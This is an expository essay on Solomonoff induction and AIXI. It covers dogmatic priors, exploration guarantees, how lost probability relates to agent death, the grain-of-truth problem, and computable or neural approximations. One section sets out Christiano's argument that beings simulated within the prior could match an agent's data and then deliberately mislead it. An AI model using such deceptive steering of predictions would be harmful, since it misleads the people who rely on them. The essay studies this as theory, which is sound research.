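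Pulling the left lever forever is worth 0.5. If the agent tries the right lever first, there is a 1/4 chance that it earns 1 forever, for a total of 1. Otherwise it earns nothing at the first step and then switches to the left lever, for a total of 0.25. The expected total is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.25, or about 0.44, so the agent pulls the left lever.

Both hypotheses assigned probability one to the resulting reward of 0.5, so their weights stay the same. The agent therefore faces the same choice at every later step and always makes the same decision. A more patient agent, which discounts future rewards by only 10% per step, would value trying the right lever at about 0.59 and pull it.

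### Accurate predictions along one path

The impatient agent perfectly predicts the results of the lever it pulls, even if the right lever would give twice the reward. Hutter proved a general version of this, which Leike and Hutter call on-policy convergence. If the true environment has positive weight in the mixture, then with probability one the value the agent expects from its own policy approaches the policy's true value.

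The proof reduces the problem to sequence prediction. Once we fix a policy, each environment produces an ordinary distribution over histories. The mixture dominates the true distribution, with the true environment's weight as the constant. Dominance implies strong merging, which means that the mixture's probabilities for all future events approach the true ones. Since total reward lies in a fixed range, its expected value under the mixture also approaches the true expected value.

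This argument applies only to the histories that the chosen policy produces. Nothing corrects the agent's beliefs about the right lever, and its record shows no problem because it receives the 0.5 it expects. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

### A prior that punishes every departure

Leike and Hutter show how to construct, for any computable policy, however poor, a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy. They call this a dogmatic prior.

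The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds a punishing environment. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, the punishing environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The policy is computable, so a program can check whether the agent has departed from it and can therefore approximate the punishing environment's probabilities from below.

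The new prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. This is still a universal mixture, since it contains everything that ξ contains. While the agent follows the policy, the two parts give every percept the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes. For ε = 0.01, and with values scaled so that the maximum is 1, the agent's choice looks like this:

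| | Current weight | Value of following the policy | Value of departing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punishing environment | 99% | v | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 1% | v | At most 1 |
| Both together | 100% | v | At most about 0.0099 |

The agent follows the policy as long as v, the value that ξ expects from the policy, is above 0.01. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never gets the evidence that could disprove its belief that departing will be punished.

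Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI keeps to this policy and earns an average of 1/3 per step, although guessing at random would earn 1/2.

As a predictor, the dogmatic prior is almost as good as the original. It gives every series of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, so its regret relative to ξ is at most 7.7 bits. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine can harm a predictor, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem can exist for AIXI.

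Their results also undermine earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim uses Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is a policy's expected reward under a universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same mixture as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the mixtures differ. Another claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is true of every policy, because if two policies ever act differently, some computable environment always rewards the first from then on and never rewards the second.

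Leike and Hutter say the machines behind such priors should count as unnatural, although nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. But the two-lever example shows that moderate pessimism about an untested action is enough to cause milder failures, even without a contrived prior. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting rewards before it has had time to explore.

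### Agents that explore

One reply is to change how the agent uses the prior. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analyse an agent that repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the remaining discount weight has passed.
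3. Update the weights and draw again.

In the lever example, each draw has a 1/4 chance of picking the hypothesis that the right lever pays 1. When that happens, the agent pulls the right lever and learns whether it does. The chance that it still hasn't pulled that lever after 20 draws is about 0.3%. Sampling also overcomes a dogmatic prior in this way. The true environment's weight almost surely doesn't fall to zero, so the agent eventually draws that environment and tests whether the punishment is real.

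*Thompson Sampling* proves that, for any countable class of environments that includes the true one, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value approaches zero. The agent can still make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become less and less probable. The paper left open whether any agent could close the gap with probability one in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that does, called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. The proof requires Inq to look only a bounded number of steps ahead.

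These guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation onwards, so they are weaker than they sound. Suppose one of several doors leads to a room with no exit and no rewards. Once the agent is inside, every action is equally bad and therefore optimal, so the guarantee still holds. The agent also has to try such doors, because there might be a large reward behind one. To show that the average reward catches up with that of the best policy from the start, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

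*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents with guarantees of this kind must "try everything" infinitely often, unless they can count on near-maximal rewards forever. Every conceivable event then eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

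Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In one example in *Thompson Sampling*, the first lever gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If there are 1,000 other levers and the first gives 0.999, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever and loses about 1 unit of reward over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling loses about 500 units because it tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one. Whether exploration is worthwhile thus depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know.

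### Does lost probability mean death?

M and AIXI's mixture both give some probability to programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can sum to less than one. A predictor can correct this by dividing each probability by the sum, but an agent needs to assign a value to the futures in which output stops.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the lost probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the environment produces no percept, the agent can take no further action. They prove that this is equivalent to entering a state in which every reward is 0.

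The range of the rewards then affects behaviour. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If we subtract a little more than 1 from every reward, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. In standard reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, this shift doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

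An agent that survives also becomes too confident that it is safe. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step, and the normalised version of that environment produces the same percepts without the danger. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the true environment relative to the safe one by 0.9. After 50 steps, this ratio has fallen by a factor of about 194, because only the agent's death could count in favour of the true environment. But if only one action is deadly, such as stepping off a cliff, and the agent never takes it, the two environments make the same predictions and the agent continues to believe in the danger.

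In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match the real chance of death. They consider it equally natural to interpret lost probability as ignorance, since a hypothesis that stops making predictions leaves open what happens next. On this interpretation, a semimeasure stands for a set of distributions, one for each way of sharing out the lost probability, much like one of Kosoy's incomplete models. The agent can then value a policy by its worst expected result over the set.

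The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half of the time the environment produces no percept and the sequence ends. The discounts are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Value if lost probability means death | Worst-case value if it means ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

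If the end of the sequence means death, the agent receives the first reward of 2 with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so the policy is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the environment has no lower reward. The policy is then worth at least 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, where the extra 1/3 comes from the steps at which the agent receives 2.

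If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives no reward and the two interpretations agree. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise instead.

Levin's reason for allowing lost probability had nothing to do with data sources that die, so it fits the ignorance reading better. An agent that used a mixture of computable measures instead would have to represent death explicitly, as a hypothesis about its percepts.

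### Worlds that contain similar agents

So far, we have assumed that the true environment is among the hypotheses. This assumption fails if the environment contains another AIXI. Leike proved that AIXI's policy is not even limit-computable, although limit-computable policies can come as close to its value as we like. An environment whose percepts depend on a second AIXI's actions is therefore not generally lower semicomputable, so on-policy convergence no longer follows.

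Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer considered players who know the rules of a repeated game but not each other's policies. If each player gives the others' actual policies positive probability (a "grain of truth") and plays the best response to its beliefs, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone. The problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

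*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a higher reward at each step but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One class of policies contains those that cooperate until a fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, which is also in the class. If we add the policy of copying the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

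Enlarging the class to all computable policies doesn't help. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. For any computable, deterministic player, there is a program that can simulate that player and win every time. So an agent that learns to respond well to every computable policy can't itself be both computable and deterministic.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that Kusum later used for prediction. A program can query it about whether another program prints a 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly unless that probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random. A program that queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no, therefore prints a 1 exactly half the time.

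The class contains every environment that a program with this oracle can compute. The oracle also reassigns any lost probability, so all of them are proper measures. To show that the best policies are in the class too, suppose that an agent has two actions, with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1. A program can print a 1 with probability

(V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2.

This is above one half exactly when the first action is better, so one question to the oracle identifies the better action. If the two actions have equal value, the oracle may answer at random, which produces the randomised play that games like matching pennies require. The agents' policies are therefore in the class their priors cover. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate these agents.

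A grain of truth still doesn't ensure good play if the agents have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give both players in matching pennies dogmatic priors. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win them all by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Neither ever changes, even though both priors give the true situation positive weight. Thompson sampling also solves this problem. In any computable game, known or not, the probability that each player using it is within a given margin of its best response approaches one.

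*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this construction with oracles for alphabets of more than two symbols. Its class of limit-computable strategies has the grain-of-truth property for every computable game, and some of these strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium even in unknown games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework for multi-agent learning and also treats dogmatic priors as an obstacle and extra exploration as the remedy.

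### Could a hypothesis steer the predictions?

The computer scientist Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings inside some hypotheses might manipulate M. A short program could simulate a universe with simple laws in which such beings evolve. M weights each program by its length, regardless of running time, so even an enormous simulation can have a large weight if its program is short. If the beings realized that someone elsewhere was using M to make decisions, they could make their program's output match that person's data for a long time and then differ when they chose.

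This would matter only if the program's weight were comparable to that of the correct hypothesis. Christiano thinks this is possible because the correct hypothesis needs bits to specify where in the universe the data come from, as well as the laws of physics. The beings could save some of these bits by reasoning about which data important decisions are likely to depend on.

The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose the correct program is 1,000 bits long, the manipulated one is 990, and their outputs agree for the first billion bits and differ at the next. If we ignore all other programs, the manipulated one has 1,024 times as much weight until they differ. M therefore gives the correct value of that next bit a probability of 1 in 1,025. The log loss on that bit is about 10 bits, well within the limit of 1,000, and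 the manipulated program's weight then falls to zero.

If the manipulated program were instead 20 bits longer than the correct one, its false prediction would get a probability of less than one in a million. The outcome of the dispute therefore depends on which program is shorter, which in turn depends on the universal machine. No general method can find the shortest programs.

Even if Christiano is right, M can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times in this example. Over a billion bits, that has a negligible effect on a predictor's average loss. But an agent could lose everything by acting on just one of those predictions, if it can't undo the action.

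## How far does the theory carry over to predictors that can be built?

People can build only computable predictors, and M is not computable. The usual remedy is to limit the sum that defines M. For a string of length n, we run every input up to a maximum length for a maximum number of steps, and add up the weights of the inputs that print the string. Both limits grow with n by a fixed rule. Normalising the results gives a computable measure, and raising the limits brings it closer to M.

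By Putnam's argument, every such computable version has a computable bad sequence, on which it never gives the correct bit a probability above 0.6. If the version's own program has 500 bits, adding some fixed instructions for choosing the less probable bit turns it into a program for the bad sequence. M therefore loses only about 500 bits, plus a constant, on the whole sequence, while the computable version loses more than 730,000 bits in the first million steps. Another version with high enough limits can learn this sequence, but Putnam's argument also gives a bad sequence for that version.

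### Neth's dilemma

The bad sequences also break the agreement between different versions of M. Neth turns this into a dilemma for anyone who answers two standard complaints about Solomonoff induction at once:

1. M depends on the choice of universal machine, which looks subjective. Defenders answer that any two universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate, so the choice eventually stops mattering.
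2. Nobody can compute M. Defenders answer that people can use a computable approximation.
3. An approximation that people can use has to be a computable measure. It must be computable because the point is to calculate with it. It must be a measure because probabilities that don't add up leave their owner open to a set of bets that is certain to lose.
4. Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
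5. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences. The first answer relies on the theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which requires each prior to give positive probability to whatever the other does. It therefore no longer guarantees convergence.

The first answer needs M itself, and the second gives M up.

Two approximations can disagree badly. Let p be one of them, and let q give half its weight to p and half to the hypothesis that the data will follow p's bad sequence. If the data do follow it, p gives the first 20 bits a probability of at most 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. After those bits, q assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the bad sequence continuing forever, while p assigns this a probability of zero, however many more bits arrive.

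Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that generalizes this. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two ending in maximal disagreement. In the example, q initially gives this outcome probability one half, while p gives probability one to the two agreeing.

A defender could say that M is still the real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. Another defence is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But then they all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, an assumption Solomonoff's method was supposed not to need.

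A better reply is to cover only the predictors that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps they take for the nth bit is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. A program can list these predictors by pairing every program with every such time limit and using a probability of one half whenever a program misses its limit. A weighted sum over this list is computable, and the regret bound and the convergence theorem still hold for every predictor on the list.

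Two people may give the listed predictors very different weights. But any event with probability zero under one person's mixture has probability zero under every predictor on the list, and therefore under the other person's mixture. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies again, so the two mixtures almost surely converge on data from any listed source. "Natural" and "gruesome" machines also produce the same list, as long as each can imitate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown.

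Convergence can then answer the objection about the weights, but not the one about the list. The sequence on which the mixture predicts badly is still computable, but computing it takes more than polynomial time. Neth's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who wants a usable method that assumes nothing beyond computability, but it is much weaker against someone who only wants to predict nearly as well as any reasonably fast competitor.

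### Is there an efficient version?

The mixture over this list is computable but far too slow to use, because averaging over all 100-bit programs would mean running about 10³⁰ of them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results from complexity theory about shortcuts.

In their setting, the source is an s-bit program that may use random bits, runs for at most t steps, and produces m blocks of n bits each. The predictor must come within ε of the true distribution of the next block at all but a fraction δ of the positions. Without a time limit, Solomonoff induction achieves this once m is about s/(ε²δ). For a 1,000-bit source, with ε and δ both 10%, this is about a million blocks, ignoring constants.

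The main theorem assumes that an efficient randomised algorithm can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Given a string, the algorithm has to distinguish between two cases: some short program prints the string quickly, or no short program prints it at any speed. If such an algorithm exists, a predictor can meet the same standard in time polynomial in all the quantities involved, provided that m is at least about

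n² × s/(ε⁶δ⁵).

With one-bit blocks, the same example now needs about 10¹⁴ blocks instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. It is an open problem whether a million would be enough.

The proof starts from a known method for sampling continuations of a string. The method's running time is exponential in the string's computational depth, which is roughly how many extra bits it takes to describe the string if only fast programs are allowed. When the string is the whole past, its depth can be as large as s, so for s = 1000 the method could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is infeasible.

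The proof therefore divides the sequence into long stretches. When predicting within one stretch, programs are given all the earlier stretches as input, so they have to account for only the current one. The total depth is still about s bits, but with enough stretches it averages about log t bits per stretch. An exponential of log t is only a power of t. Starting afresh on each stretch adds about log t bits to the loss, so the stretches must be long enough to make this negligible per symbol.

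Cryptographers have strong reasons to hope that the assumption is false, because it would rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most modern encryption depends on these functions. A stream cipher, for example, expands a secret key of 256 bits into a long string. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can distinguish this string from coin flips, so every efficient predictor has a loss of about one bit for each bit of the string. M's total loss would be at most 256 bits, plus the length of the cipher's program and a constant.

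So if secure ciphers exist, no efficient predictor can match M even on sources that are fast and simple. This is a more practical limit than Putnam's, whose bad sequences depend on the predictor. Goldberg and colleagues point out that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The limit would therefore allow success on ordinary data such as text or images, which nobody designed to hide their patterns.

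### Networks trained on the outputs of programs

A neural network can learn a mixture's predictions from examples, without running any programs when it predicts. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by training several kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, to predict sequences generated by running programs on universal Turing machines.

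The toy machine with three commands, which prints zeros, prints ones or copies its input, shows why this could work. Suppose we run it 64,000 times on coin tosses. On average, 32,000 runs print only zeros, 16,000 print only ones and 16,000 print random bits. About 18,000 outputs begin with 111: all 16,000 that contain only ones and an eighth of the random outputs. About 17,000 of these have another 1 next. That proportion, 17/18, equals the machine's prediction for a 1 after 111.

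A network trained only on the outputs can learn this proportion without representing the three commands. Training with log loss favors learning it, because no predictor has a lower expected log loss on data from a mixture than the mixture itself.

Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that data from universal machines are valuable for training, and that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from them. Young reports that the transformers did better than the other networks on these data, but did worse on sequences whose lengths did not occur in training. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, trace this weakness to the positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents each symbol's position in the sequence.

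At best, the effective prior of such a network is the distribution that generated its training data. The generator has to stop each program after a limited number of steps, so that distribution covers only what programs can print within the limit. "Universal" therefore describes the machine that made the data better than it describes the trained network. A network may predict well outside its training distribution, but the argument from log loss doesn't imply that it will.

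*Understanding is Compression* (2024) draws a bolder conclusion from the same argument. A model fully trained with log loss converges to the best Bayesian predictor, so the paper claims that large models make it possible to "bypass the uncomputable Solomonoff priors". But that predictor is the best one for the training distribution. If a program generates that distribution, the predictor is another computable measure, and there is a sequence it predicts badly. Full training is also an idealisation, since real networks have limited size and data.

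### The bias of an untrained network

Before training, a neural network with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, measured this bias for Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no output for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. According to Sterkenburg, the researchers repeatedly drew the weights of a fully connected network at random and recorded which function it computed. Each function's frequency over many draws serves as its probability under the network's prior.

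With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 possible combinations, so a function is a table of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ of them. A uniform prior would give each one a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The network's prior is far from uniform. It roughly follows

2^(−K̃(f)),

where K̃(f) is a measure of the function's complexity derived from Lempel–Ziv compression, which saves space by referring back to repeated patterns. Under this formula, a function with a complexity of 30 is about a million times as probable as one with a complexity of 50. Changing how they drew the random weights made little difference to the pattern.

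Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why networks generalise well, if real data are simple in the same sense. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since all hypotheses are possible in principle and simpler ones are exponentially more probable.

The similarity has limits. The prior covers functions on a fixed number of inputs. This is a finite set, and a short lookup table can represent any function in it, so including them all is easy. Lempel–Ziv complexity also differs from Kolmogorov complexity on many long strings. A short program can generate a table of the first million binary digits of π, but the table's Lempel–Ziv complexity is about the same as that of a million coin flips. Mingard and colleagues found similar results with other measures of complexity, so the evidence supports a bias towards simple functions in some broad sense, but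 not specifically in Solomonoff's sense.

Two later attempts apply the idea to language models, which predict text. Young reports that Wan and Mei (2025) found that a model improves more when fine-tuned (trained further) on examples it predicted badly than on examples it predicted well. Wan and Mei relate this to Bayesian updating, in which surprising data change the weights on hypotheses most. But most models trained with log loss would show the same effect, because a bad prediction produces a larger correction.

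Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, used GPT-4 to generate six hypotheses about each of a set of small visual puzzles. They multiplied each hypothesis's accuracy by a simplicity score, which falls linearly from 1 for the shortest hypothesis to 0 for the longest. The longest therefore always gets zero weight, even if it is the only correct one. The prior covers only about six hypotheses, and the method mostly borrows a preference for short ones from Solomonoff induction. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not universal, since no scoring rule can recover a hypothesis that GPT-4 does not generate.

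### Where a continuous model fits inside M

These experiments compare networks with M from the outside. Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to relate them more directly.

M sums over discrete programs, while a network has continuous weights. Bayesian statistics handles continuous parameters with the evidence, Zₙ, which is the probability a model gives to the first n observations, averaged over a prior on its parameters. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) shows that a single monotone machine can closely approximate this average for every n.

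Their machine uses its random input to choose a parameter value, but only as precisely as it needs at the time:

1. It starts with the whole range of parameters and draws the first observation using the value at the centre.
2. Before each later observation, it divides the current region if necessary and picks one part at random, with probabilities that match the prior.
3. At step t, the region has to be small enough that moving to any other value inside it changes the log probability of an observation by at most 1/t².

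For a coin with an unknown bias between 1/4 and 3/4, a small change in the bias alters the log probability of each flip's outcome by at most four times as much. So by the hundredth flip, the machine needs the bias only to within 1/40,000.

The errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the evidence. M's total log loss exceeds that of the Bayesian average by at most 2.4 bits plus the length of the machine's code.

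The result requires a computable model with its parameters in a bounded region. Probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, and every possible observation must have at least some fixed probability. If the observations are also independent draws from one distribution, and the model meets further technical conditions, the extra loss relative to the best parameter value is at most about

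λ log n.

Here λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective size from singular learning theory. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, so with 1,000 parameters and a million observations, λ log₂ n is about 10,000 bits. In a singular model, where many parameter values can produce the same distribution, λ can be smaller. If λ were 50, λ log₂ n would be about 1,000 bits for the same number of observations.

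This is only an upper limit, because M may include much shorter explanations of the same data. It also concerns a Bayesian average over all the weights, whereas ordinary training produces one particular set of weights. M includes the Bayesian version of any network that meets the conditions, but no such network includes M. The theorem is therefore good evidence that M would do well wherever these models do, but not that the models do well because they resemble M.

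### Training as a change of universal machine

The other paper, Young's, uses a two-level prior that treats documents as separate draws from one source, and compares training a network to updating the upper level. After any set of documents, the updated prior is equivalent to Solomonoff induction on some universal machine, up to a constant factor. Training therefore amounts to replacing one universal machine with another that suits the data better.

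The total extra loss has a fixed limit, so the average extra loss per document approaches zero as documents accumulate. Young therefore calls the method the ideal unbounded solution to learning from sets of sequences, just as Solomonoff induction is for a single sequence.

The claim assumes that the order of the documents carries no information. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the documents behave as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every document from it independently. Young also needs this random choice to follow a distribution that a program can approximate from below. Earlier work proved a computable version of the theorem for sequences of real numbers, and Young expects it to extend to strings but doesn't prove it. The claim to be the unique ideal depends on this step, though the bound on the loss holds without it.

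The two-level prior and M are equally uncomputable. Young replies that language models are remarkably capable and resemble Solomonoff induction in structure, so the theory can be useful even though nobody can run it. He is more worried that the theory treats every program separately. Practical systems probably merge programs that make similar predictions and reuse parts of them.

### Is M a useful ideal?

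Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg separates this into a descriptive claim, that machine learning is getting closer to M, and a prescriptive one, that researchers should try to get closer.

He objects to the description, arguing that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of M. His argument covers even a program that always predicts the opposite of what the past suggests. As before, we can build a machine that runs an ordinary universal machine after a prefix of 50 ones, and runs this program on every other input. An approximation that tries only codes of up to 40 bits will find only this program. It is still a step towards a universal prior, because raising the limit would eventually bring in everything else. If even this predictor counts as approximating M, we learn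 nothing about modern networks from being told that they approximate it too.

The advice also doesn't specify which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate. Every computable version lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive, so the theory gives no basis for ranking one above another in the short run. Sterkenburg argues that adding "prefer simple hypotheses" doesn't help, because every predictor favors short descriptions in some code. That leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to study the particular assumptions of each learning method.

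Defenders can reply that the perverse machine works only because we chose it after seeing the predictor. If we fix an ordinary machine first, the perverse program gets a long code, and its regret relative to a good approximation soon becomes very large. "Closer to M" then has a definite meaning. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) favours methods that fix the machine in advance, run or sample many small programs on it, and count how often each output appears. Repeating the count on other machines shows how much the choice of machine matters.

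This reply shows that the description isn't empty, but it also supports much of Sterkenburg's point about the advice. The theorems can't justify choosing an ordinary machine, because they hold for the perverse machine too. The justification has to come from experience of which patterns occur in the world, so the choice of machine is an assumption like any other.

Experiments are then needed to find out whether real networks resemble M on a machine fixed in advance. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* proposes comparing sequences that look equally random to an ordinary compressor but differ in the length of their shortest programs. For example, a network could be tested on coin flips and on the outputs of short programs that were not in its training data. M's total loss on the program outputs would level off, while a Lempel–Ziv compressor's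 total loss would keep growing by about one bit per bit on both.

Defenders would have evidence that M describes something real about the network if its loss depended mainly on program length. If the loss depended instead on repeated patterns or on similarity to the training data, it would be better to follow Sterkenburg's advice and study the particular bias. A fair test would have to exclude programs like stream ciphers, because no efficient predictor could find the patterns in their output. The same paper reports that better predictive compression did not improve access to the mechanism behind the data, which counts against treating low loss as a sign of Solomonoff induction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how robust learned universal predictors are.

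To support the advice, the theory would also have to lead to better designs. Young offers one candidate, keeping documents separate during training. He cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, who got better results when they prevented a language model from using text from other documents in its predictions. But a simpler explanation is that unrelated text interferes with the model's predictions. The evidence would be more convincing if a design choice that follows from the theory improved predictions where simpler explanations gave no reason to expect it.
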